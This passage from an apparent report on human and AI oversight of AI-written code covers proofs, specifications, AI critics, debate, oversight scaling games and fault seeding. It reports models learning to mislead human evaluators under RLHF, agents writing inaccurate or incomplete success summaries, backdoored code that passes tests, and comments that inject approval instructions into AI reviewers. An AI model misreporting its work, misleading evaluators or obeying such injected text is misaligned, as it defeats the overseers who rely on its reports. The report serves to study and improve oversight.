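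Butler and Finelli also considered a way around this, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and nobody can establish that to the required precision without the same impossible amount of testing. Passing tests, however many, therefore can't on their own justify leaving a flight computer's code unread. The argument doesn't count against testing a refund function, where an error rate below 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable.

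### What a proof leaves to read

A test tries one input, whereas formal verification covers every input that the specification allows. Somebody writes the specification, which states in a precise language what the program must do. Somebody, or an AI system, then writes a proof that the code does this. A checker, which is itself a program, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones. For the refund function, the specification might be:

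refund = price × (days in the month − days used) ÷ days in the month, to the nearest cent

This has to hold for every price, every month and every number of days from zero to the length of the month. No valid proof could show that the function with the 30 in it meets this specification. Anyone who attempted one would notice at the start that the function doesn't receive a date.

An overseer can accept such a proof without reading it, but they still have to read the specification, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, such as that the price is for one month. They also have to confirm that the proof is about the code the company runs, and they have to trust the checker. Trusting the checker is much like trusting a compiler, since it follows fixed rules and many people use it.

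One example from mathematics is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the first version of Andrew Wiles's proof, from 1993, contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor's help. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

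In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely by itself, in a proof language called Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 300 lines an hour, reading it would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The statement that it proves is far shorter, and in Lean looks roughly like this:

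```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up, and the last part means that the two sides are never equal. A reader has to spend perhaps an afternoon checking that these lines match Fermat's claim, that "whole number" and "power" have their usual definitions, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions the proof uses.

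The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a different computer-checked proof, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's version follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument instead of the more modern route Buzzard had chosen. The choice of route matters to someone who wants to understand the theorem, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it is true.

### Why software is harder to specify than a theorem

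Fermat wrote down the theorem in about 1637, and mathematicians have agreed ever since on what it means. Ordinary software rarely has such an agreed statement of what it should do. Even the refund formula leaves open what happens with annual plans, discounts, failed payments and customers who cancel at midnight in another time zone. A complete specification of a billing system could run to hundreds of pages, and someone would have to check those too. Stoica uses the key-value store to argue that people always intend more than they write in a prompt, and few would think to specify that a database has to store its data.

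The other difficulty is where the specification comes from. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) argues that verification finds faults by revealing where the specification and the code disagree, which works because people write the two separately. When an AI system derives the code from the specification, they almost never disagree, so a mistake in one carries over to the other. Suppose the agent turns "refund the unused part of the month" into a formula that assumes every month has 30 days, then writes code to match and proves that the code meets the formula. The proof would be valid, but a customer in February would still get $16 when the company owed $15.

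A proof may also be about a design that the running program no longer follows. Engineers use the language TLA+ to specify how a system should behave, usually before they build it. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a known weakness of such specifications: nothing ties them to the code, so the two drift apart. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording what the running program does and comparing that record with the specification.

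The word "proven" on a website may mean even less. Kingsbury (2026), in *ParticleDB 1.1.4*, tested a database whose home page advertised it as "formally proven" with TLA+. Jepsen, the testing organisation that published the analysis, describes the database as built "for and with AI". No TLA+ specification was available during the work, so Kingsbury couldn't tell what, if anything, had been proved, or whether it applied to the database as built. The tests found 96 issues, including lost data and deleted tables that came back distorted. Most appeared with a single server and a single user. Orkes, which makes the database and paid for the tests, has since fixed most of the issues and says a later release deals with the rest.

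AI systems are making proofs much easier to write. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) reports that the best model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets in a benchmark drawn from the specifications of 95 real systems and protocols. It adds that until about a year earlier, almost nobody had written such proofs because they took so much expertise. As proofs get easier, more of an overseer's effort should go into the specification.

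The specification can be useful even if it is incomplete. An overseer could ask for a proof that a refund is never negative and never more than the customer paid. Anyone can understand that rule, and the faulty function breaks it whenever it returns a negative refund. The rule wouldn't catch the $16 in February, which is within those limits. Checking short rules like this is probably the best use of proof in ordinary software, because a person can read the rules and see whether they are right.

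### Can programmers tell a good specification from a bad one?

The advice to read the specification instead of the code is useful only if people can judge specifications. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether they can judge assertions, which are about the smallest kind of specification. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. The assertions in the experiment described what a function's result should look like.

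The 86 participants all knew Python, and about two thirds were professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, with a description of what each function does and an assertion an AI model had written for it. They were told to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too. Half of the assertions were wrong.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
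| Share that participants judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when they judged correctly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when they judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants caught wrong assertions about as often as they would have by tossing a coin. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better, as far as the experiment could detect.

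By these figures, reviewers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and objected to 26% of the correct ones. If 10% of assertions were wrong, reviewers this accurate would reduce that share to about 7% among the assertions they approved. Only about one in six of their objections would be justified.

The hardest case shows how small a mistake can be. The function takes two lists and returns the items they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion made its own list of common items to compare with the result, but kept any repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, and the assertion rejects it because it expects two. About nine in ten people recognised the correct assertion for this function, but only one in ten spotted that this one was wrong. (Each figure comes from only a dozen or so people.)

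Participants who saw a plain-English comment describing the assertion were no more accurate than those who saw none. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made people less accurate than comments that matched it exactly, and more confident than they were with no comment. An overseer who can't read a specification may therefore be no better off asking an agent to summarise it.

The experiment probably overstates the danger of wrong assertions and understates the danger of assertions that check too little. A wrong assertion, as Kaufman and Murali defined it, sometimes rejects a correct result. People tend to notice that kind of mistake because the program raises an error and someone investigates, although an agent might respond by changing correct code to satisfy the assertion. An assertion that checks too little raises no such error. Participants also rated how completely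 each assertion described its function, but for correct assertions these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would make fewer mistakes, and possibly subtler ones.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a specific example that broke it, most often to confirm a suspicion. Metadata describes a tool called PICK that also uses specific examples. PICK takes several possible specifications for the same request, finds situations where they give different results, and asks the person what should happen in each. For refunds, it might ask whether a customer who pays $30 and cancels after 14 days in February should get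 $15 or $16. A billing manager can answer that without reading any formula, but PICK will ask it only if one of the candidate specifications uses the actual length of the month.

### What the agent says it did

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary, which is often all its overseer reads. The summary can be wrong even when the agent has worked hard on the task. For example, an agent might spend a day speeding up a billing program and report that it now runs twice as fast. If the agent timed only the easiest cases, the real gain could be much smaller, and the overseer would find out only by timing the program on ordinary work.

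Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. The agent that wrote the refund function might have looked for the terms of service, failed to find the file and fallen back on 30 days. If it then reported only that "refunds now work", the overseer would not learn what they needed to know, which is that the 30 days didn't come from the terms.

A confident but wrong diagnosis may sound right even to the person who wrote the code. Trail of Bits describes a developer who asked Claude for help when Vendetect, a tool that detects plagiarised code, crashed on their computer. Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The tool's author, who hadn't looked at that function for months, found the explanation plausible, and the crash had gone. But the tool now produced no output and failed its tests. Two files whose names differed only in capital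 letters had caused the crash, because the developer's computer couldn't tell them apart.

The value of an agent's summary depends on how often the agent would write the same summary for faulty work. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reports success after 95% of its sound changes and 85% of its faulty ones. If one change in ten is faulty, a report of success lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. An agent that usually stops when its tests pass will report success on most defects that those tests miss.

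Summaries are still useful for deciding what to check. If an agent says that it ran 200 tests and all of them passed, the overseer can rerun them or look at the harness's record of what the agent did. It would probably help more to ask the agent to list the decisions it made that the request didn't specify. A billing manager who read "I counted every month as 30 days" would immediately see what was wrong. But the agent may leave the decision that matters off the list.

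### Two cases for shipping code unread

Addy Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, used to advise programmers to review every generated line, but now thinks careful reading is only one of several ways to check a change. Under Osmani's approach, a person, an agent or both still review every change in some way, and one person is responsible for deciding whether to release it. That person decides how closely to look based on how sensitive the code is and how good the automated checks are.

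Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code eventually. How soon depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. Both are easy for the wording of a help page. For refunds, checking is fairly easy if someone knows what the company promised, but undoing a year of wrong payments is hard. Osmani contrasts this with a post by an engineer at a large company who had spent the first two weeks of a new job approving code that nobody read. In Osmani's view, the company had stopped reading code before it had anything to replace reading with.

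The weak point is the person who owns the decision, who has to judge how much scrutiny a change needs before looking at it closely. A two-line refund function, for example, doesn't look sensitive. Osmani counts passing tests and trouble-free running in production as a pretty good signal, but code with a silent defect also passes its tests and runs without visible trouble.

Monperrus (2026), in the position paper *The End of Code Review*, argues that compulsory human review of agents' code provides only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible, and have other agents check the rest. The paper presents no new data. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies that when an experienced engineer reads a change and can't understand it,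 that is useful information, because it may mean the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. Tests and proofs don't reveal this, because code can be correct and still be too hard for people to repair later.

Aaron Stannard makes a narrower case in *Software 2.0*, with a working example called ShellSyntaxTree. This program breaks down the commands people and AI systems type to control a computer. Stannard's AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to recognise commands that the user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, yet Stannard rarely reads any of ShellSyntaxTree's code, and at the time of writing had left an agent working on it for two and a half days.

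Stannard relies on three safeguards. First, the program only describes how a command is structured, and it refuses commands too complex to analyse. Second, it must give the expected result for thousands of commands, many from real Netclaw logs, and running them all takes under a minute. Third, Stannard also runs Netclaw, so mistakes that the tests miss turn up quickly and become new tests.

These are much better conditions than most software has. The logged commands come from real use, as the 3/n rule requires, although Stannard had to make up the examples for PowerShell, one of the two command languages. Stannard also spends a lot of time writing specifications and finding examples and counterexamples, so a person still does the demanding work of working out what the program should do.

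However, this feedback reveals some mistakes more readily than others. When ShellSyntaxTree fails to recognise a harmless command, Netclaw asks the user for permission again, which is annoying and easy to notice. When it wrongly matches a dangerous command to an approved one, Netclaw doesn't ask. Stannard looks for both kinds of mistake, but the second is less likely to be noticed. An attacker could also write a command unlike any in the logs, and thousands of passes on ordinary commands would be little evidence of how the program handles it.

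Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, accepts only three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on someone else. ShellSyntaxTree is none of these, so if Stannard's safeguards are as good as they seem, Ewerlöf's list is too short. But Stannard thinks people should still read most of the code that AI writes for them. Applications that handle user data, passwords and connections to other systems take a lot of work to verify.

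## Using AI reviewers to check AI-written code

An AI system can read every line of every change, which few companies' engineers have time to do. Many teams therefore have one model write the code and another look for faults in it. A person then decides which of the reported faults are real. This is scalable oversight by critique. If the model that wrote the code also defends it before the person decides, the process becomes a debate.

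### Judging a criticism

Someone who would never have thought to test a February refund can still check a critic's claim that the refund is wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies on the same advantage. Its judges decide only whether one specific claim is correct, not whether a whole answer they may not understand is, and a polished style should sway them less.

The person still has to know what the software should do, check the AI reviewer's criticisms, tell sound ones from plausible but wrong ones, and keep looking for faults the reviewer didn't mention.

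Knowing what the software should do is often the person's strength, particularly if the model hasn't seen documents such as the terms of service.

How well people judge a criticism seems to depend on its form. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted half of the wrong assertions they read. But when participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were shown a result that exposed a defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. An AI reviewer should therefore support its explanation with an input that makes the code fail.

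Whether people will check is less certain. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted them. The mammogram readers were more likely to miss a cancer when the AI had not marked it than when they read without AI, so people may also examine code less well after a critic finds no problems in it than they would without one.

### The first AI critics

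Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. The measurements also suggested that models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

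Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that people would rank highly. Planting the bugs made the ranking easier, because people who don't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell which critique of it is best.

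CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT spotted the unsafe path check in the folder task from Perry and colleagues' experiment.

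The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial issues more often than people did. When reviewers started from the critic's comments, their critiques were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. So the reviewers mostly removed false alarms, and the critic largely determined which bugs the team found.

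The snippets were short, and the system couldn't look through a project with many files. McAleese and colleagues pointed out that the experiment therefore didn't represent the agents they expected in future.

### Training a model on what people approve

If developers train a model on people's verdicts, it may learn to satisfy the people instead of writing correct code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Because people can't rate every answer during training, developers usually use an automatic substitute for human judgement.

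Wen and colleagues observed that people evaluating programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers therefore rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Results on these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had up to ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

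After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the change wasn't due to laziness. But the later programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote.

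Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The original paper had reported a similar effect for questions about stories. Chandna and colleagues found that the model had usually been given too little of the story to answer, and the system that scored its answers had been given none of it. When they corrected this in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaming its reward.

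They also found that the training setup for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and restricted each program to 384 tokens (word fragments), a limit that may itself have encouraged cramped code. But they didn't rerun this experiment or repeat the tests with people.

The programming result is therefore weak evidence, especially because it comes from only ten evaluators. In its favour, when Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, its mistakes misled people far less often. The length limits can't explain that difference if they were the same for both models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly models respond to it. Nobody can infer the effect on a 2026 coding agent from this experiment.

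A critic trained on human ratings may also learn to write criticisms that merely sound important. McAleese and colleagues reduce this risk by planting bugs in the code, so the rater knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Two later studies replaced the human judge with a weaker AI model, which makes it practical to run thousands of cases. In the first, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models solved programming problems and logic puzzles, and weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. In one condition, the judge received only the solver's defense of its answer. In the other, it also received arguments from an equally strong critic that could agree or disagree with the solver.

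With the critic, judging improved by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no improvement. Debate was less successful on code, where it helped only one of three pairs. In all the pairs that debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers and caused few extra rejections of right ones.

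Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked the solution far less often after hearing from a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. This closely resembles automation bias in people. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

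Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit while using fewer resources. So a software team probably loses little by using plain critique instead of debate, though a person might learn more from the replies than these AI judges did.

### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight fares as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get past the other, and gave each model separate ratings as attacker and overseer. The ratings work like those of chess players:

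chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap here is the attacker's rating in the game minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the gap is zero, 24% of the time when it is 200 points, and 9% of the time when it is 400.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a measure of each model's general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off when further gains in ability stop helping. The slope of the rising part can differ between attackers and overseers, and the side with the steeper slope gains more as models improve.

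They also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This narrows the ability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 73% overall. The table shows the estimated chance of success in each game, using the best number of steps for that game, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

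| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. More encouragingly, judges got better as their general ability rose, while debaters didn't get better at fooling them.

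Backdoor Code is the closest to software review. The attacker had to change a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did because more capable models produced working backdoors more often, though they were no better at hiding them.

The 10.0% is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for code review. It comes from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, and in the matches even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. But the backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can be spread over many files. No people acted as overseers, so nobody knows what rating a tired engineer would get. However, people's ratings won't rise with each new generation of models, so the gap that the intermediate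 models have to bridge keeps growing.

### Faults that every reviewer misses

A team that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can add another. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the second adds much less. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation *ρ* between their misses:

share of faults both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

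The first term is the share that both would miss by chance. The second is the covariance, which measures how much their misses overlap beyond chance.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Correlation between reviewers' misses does proportionally more harm when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many faults get past both as would if their misses were independent. If each misses only 5%, about ten times as many do.

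Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. The students hadn't copied from one another, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

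AI models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Zietsman (2026) tested whether they also share blind spots, using short Python functions that each contained one planted bug. The AI reviewers got the code but no specification. Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of the required behaviour that a computer can run as tests.

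Claude caught five textbook bugs every time, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. In a second experiment, the bugs broke conventions of a particular trade. Claude always caught an insurance function that divided every year by 365 days, probably because a fixed number like that is a familiar warning sign. An AI reviewer might well flag the 30 in the refund function for the same reason. But in five attempts, Claude never caught that a function estimated interest rates by a method the bond market doesn't use. Each time, it questioned the sorting of the data but declared the method correct.

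The third experiment used four AI reviewers, each of which examined every function five times.

| What the function got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
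| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cost of electricity | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Using models from different companies can help, since adding Gemini to any of the others would have caught the fuel fault. But all 20 reviews failed on the diagnosis rule, and a fifth or sixth model might have failed too. All five of Claude's reviews of the fuel function stated the wrong reserves as the official rule, which was worse than not mentioning them.

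The executable specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote each one to catch a known bug, so the results don't show how many faults an ordinary team's specifications would catch. Zietsman calls the results directional. Two of the four reviewers were also related, because Amazon Q ran on a version of Claude. An accident in the second experiment was more informative. The functions' descriptions originally stated the trade conventions, which Zietsman had to remove because the reviewer was just comparing the code with its description. Telling an AI reviewer in one sentence what the company promised may therefore help it more than adding another AI reviewer would.

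In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review their own code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells code review tools and so has an interest in making this sound risky, but an agent may well repeat its mistaken assumptions when it reviews code it wrote.

### How good AI reviewers are now

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues asked eight models whether about 2,700 Java and Python functions were correct. Even the best model was often wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that such verdicts also depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the instructions. Today's models are much better than those eight, and AI reviewers can now run code as well as read it.

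The most useful recent test is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026), which had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label indicated that 55 were wrong. The reviewers saw the problem description and the whole project, and could write and run tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

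| Reviewer and effort | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
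| Haiku, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If one change in six is wrong, roughly the share Shen and colleagues found among agents' passing changes to Django, review by Opus at medium effort lowers that to about one in eleven of the changes it accepts. That is a good result for ten cents, but far from enough to make the code safe to merge unread. Two of the three researchers work at a company that makes a tool for this kind of automated review, so they had no obvious reason to understate how well it works.

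The reviewers often identified the defect but accepted the change anyway. Across all settings, they accepted a wrong change 290 times. In 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the change wrong, and in another 64 they described part of it.

Some of these acceptances may have been right. Shen and colleagues used a model to check the labels, and it judged that the problem description clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 wrong changes and didn't require it in 32. No person checked these judgements. Opus at medium or high effort caught five of the six clear cases, but six cases are far too few to establish a hit rate.

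Two AI reviewers in the study also tended to miss the same wrong changes. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 13. They both missed 21, a correlation of about 0.57, so together they caught 34 changes instead of about 42. The two models belong to the same family, and any changes mislabeled as wrong would add to the overlap, so two unrelated reviewers might do better.

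Opus had also seen many of the official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where it appeared to rely on its memory of the fix, compared with 46% in the rest. Opus may have accepted changes because they resembled the fix it remembered, although the issues it remembered may also have been harder.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in a pull request, check one another's findings and rank them. Anthropic says a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. That is more than 150 times as much as a review by Opus at medium effort cost in Shen and colleagues' study. It also reports that the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that the system found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31%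 of those with fewer than 50.

Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is impressive if they checked each one, but they may have ignored some doubtful findings without marking them. These figures also don't measure how many faults the system missed. Anthropic came closer to measuring this in another analysis, which estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so catching a third of them is a real gain, though the system would still have missed the rest.

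### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it can't last. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors a reader can't easily see, so people approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Faster agents put reviewers under more pressure to approve changes. Monperrus adds that agents can also serve the other purposes of review, for example by explaining a change to anyone who asks.

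Much of the evidence on human reviewers, including the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted, supports the first half of this argument. But an agent's approval doesn't necessarily provide the assurance that a person's lacks. Shen and colleagues' reviewers accepted about half of the wrong changes even at high effort. The best reason to replace a hurried human reader with an agent is that the agent does a similar job for a few cents.

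Monperrus accepts that an agent may miss the kind of mistake it tends to make, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before a change can merge. That would help with faults like the one in the fuel function, but not with the diagnosis rule, where all four reviewers agreed and were wrong. Monperrus also suggests training reviewers to admit uncertainty. This wouldn't have helped with the fuel rule unless Claude had known it was unsure.

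An attacker can also use a comment or variable name to hide instructions telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this, and that human reviewers aren't vulnerable to it.

Others want to keep human decisions but require them for fewer changes. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents suggest changes while accountable people make the final call on anything that alters a decision or a contract between parts of the system. On this view, people can keep up because decisions are rare even when there are many changes. Anthropic's Code Review doesn't approve pull requests, and the company calls approval "still a human call". CodeRabbit is closer to Monperrus's position. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

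These positions differ less than they seem to, since Monperrus would also keep human approval for risky changes and new architecture. The harder problem for all of them is recognising which changes contain a decision. Counting every month as 30 days was a decision about what customers are owed, but it appeared as a number in a routine change. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* proposes recording every lasting choice that an agent relies on. A separate AI reviewer might notice choices that the agent left out of the record.

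### What a person adds to a better reviewer

A person can be useful even if the AI reviewer is much better at finding faults. Suppose the AI misses 20% of faults and the person misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10%, so the weaker reviewer halves the number of faults that get through. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 20%. The person then misses every fault that the AI misses and adds nothing. (For unequal miss rates *a* and *b*, the formula is *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).)

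Teams tend to use AI review in a way that pushes people towards the second case. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking the flags reduces false alarms, as in McAleese and colleagues' experiment, but it can't expose a fault that the tool didn't flag. It can also lower the hit rate. If Opus at medium effort flags 53% of wrong changes and a person upholds nine in ten of its justified objections, together they stop only 47%.

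In the same survey, 82% of developers said their organisations still had people review most or all AI-generated code by hand. Manual review could catch what the tool missed if the person looks at the change before reading the tool's comments.

People are most likely to catch errors that an AI reviewer misses when they have knowledge the AI lacks. For example, a hospital billing specialist who knows which codes can't be a main diagnosis might catch in a minute an error that 20 AI reviews missed. An engineer who has no such extra knowledge, and reads more slowly than the AI, adds much less to its review.

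People could also decide what to do about faults that the AI has described but let pass. In Shen and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews, or 41%. If someone had read the comments on the accepted changes and acted on the 111 that named the defect, the share would have risen to 64%. This is close to the goal of scalable oversight, because the AI finds the fault and the person only has to decide whether it matters, which depends on what the software is for. But the person would also have to read the comments on sound changes, and the study doesn't show how often they would block one of those by mistake.

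If the AI is usually right when it objects, a person with the final say can do harm by overruling it. A team could let people block a change on their own judgement, but require evidence before they dismiss an AI reviewer's objection, such as a test showing that the fault doesn't occur. For the February refund, running such a test would confirm the objection in a few seconds.

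## Measuring whether an overseer would catch a fault

A company can't tell from its record of approved changes what share of faults its reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. It can estimate that share by planting known faults in changes that await review. If it plants ten and the reviewers catch four, they catch about 40% of faults of that kind.

The company also has to count how often they object to sound changes. An approval multiplies the odds that a change is faulty by

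(1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

An overseer with a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5% approves 60% of faulty software and 95% of sound software. The ratio of the two is 0.63, so an approval cuts the odds of a fault by a bit more than a third. If the hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, the ratio is one and an approval, like a flag, carries no information.

### Mills's estimate

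Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested in the early 1970s that planted faults could also show how many real ones remain. If testers find 60% of the planted faults, they have presumably found about 60% of the real ones too. So:

estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a billing system, and its testers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. The estimated number of real faults is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50, which leaves about 20 still to find. The estimate is rough because so few faults were planted. Finding 12 out of 20 is compatible with a hit rate from about 39% to 78%, so about 8 to 48 real faults could remain.

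Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, points out that the method assumes the planted faults are representative of the real ones. If the planted faults are easier to find, the estimate of how many real faults remain is too low, and planting more won't correct it. In each row of this table, the testers have found the same 12 planted faults and 30 real ones, so the team believes 20 remain.

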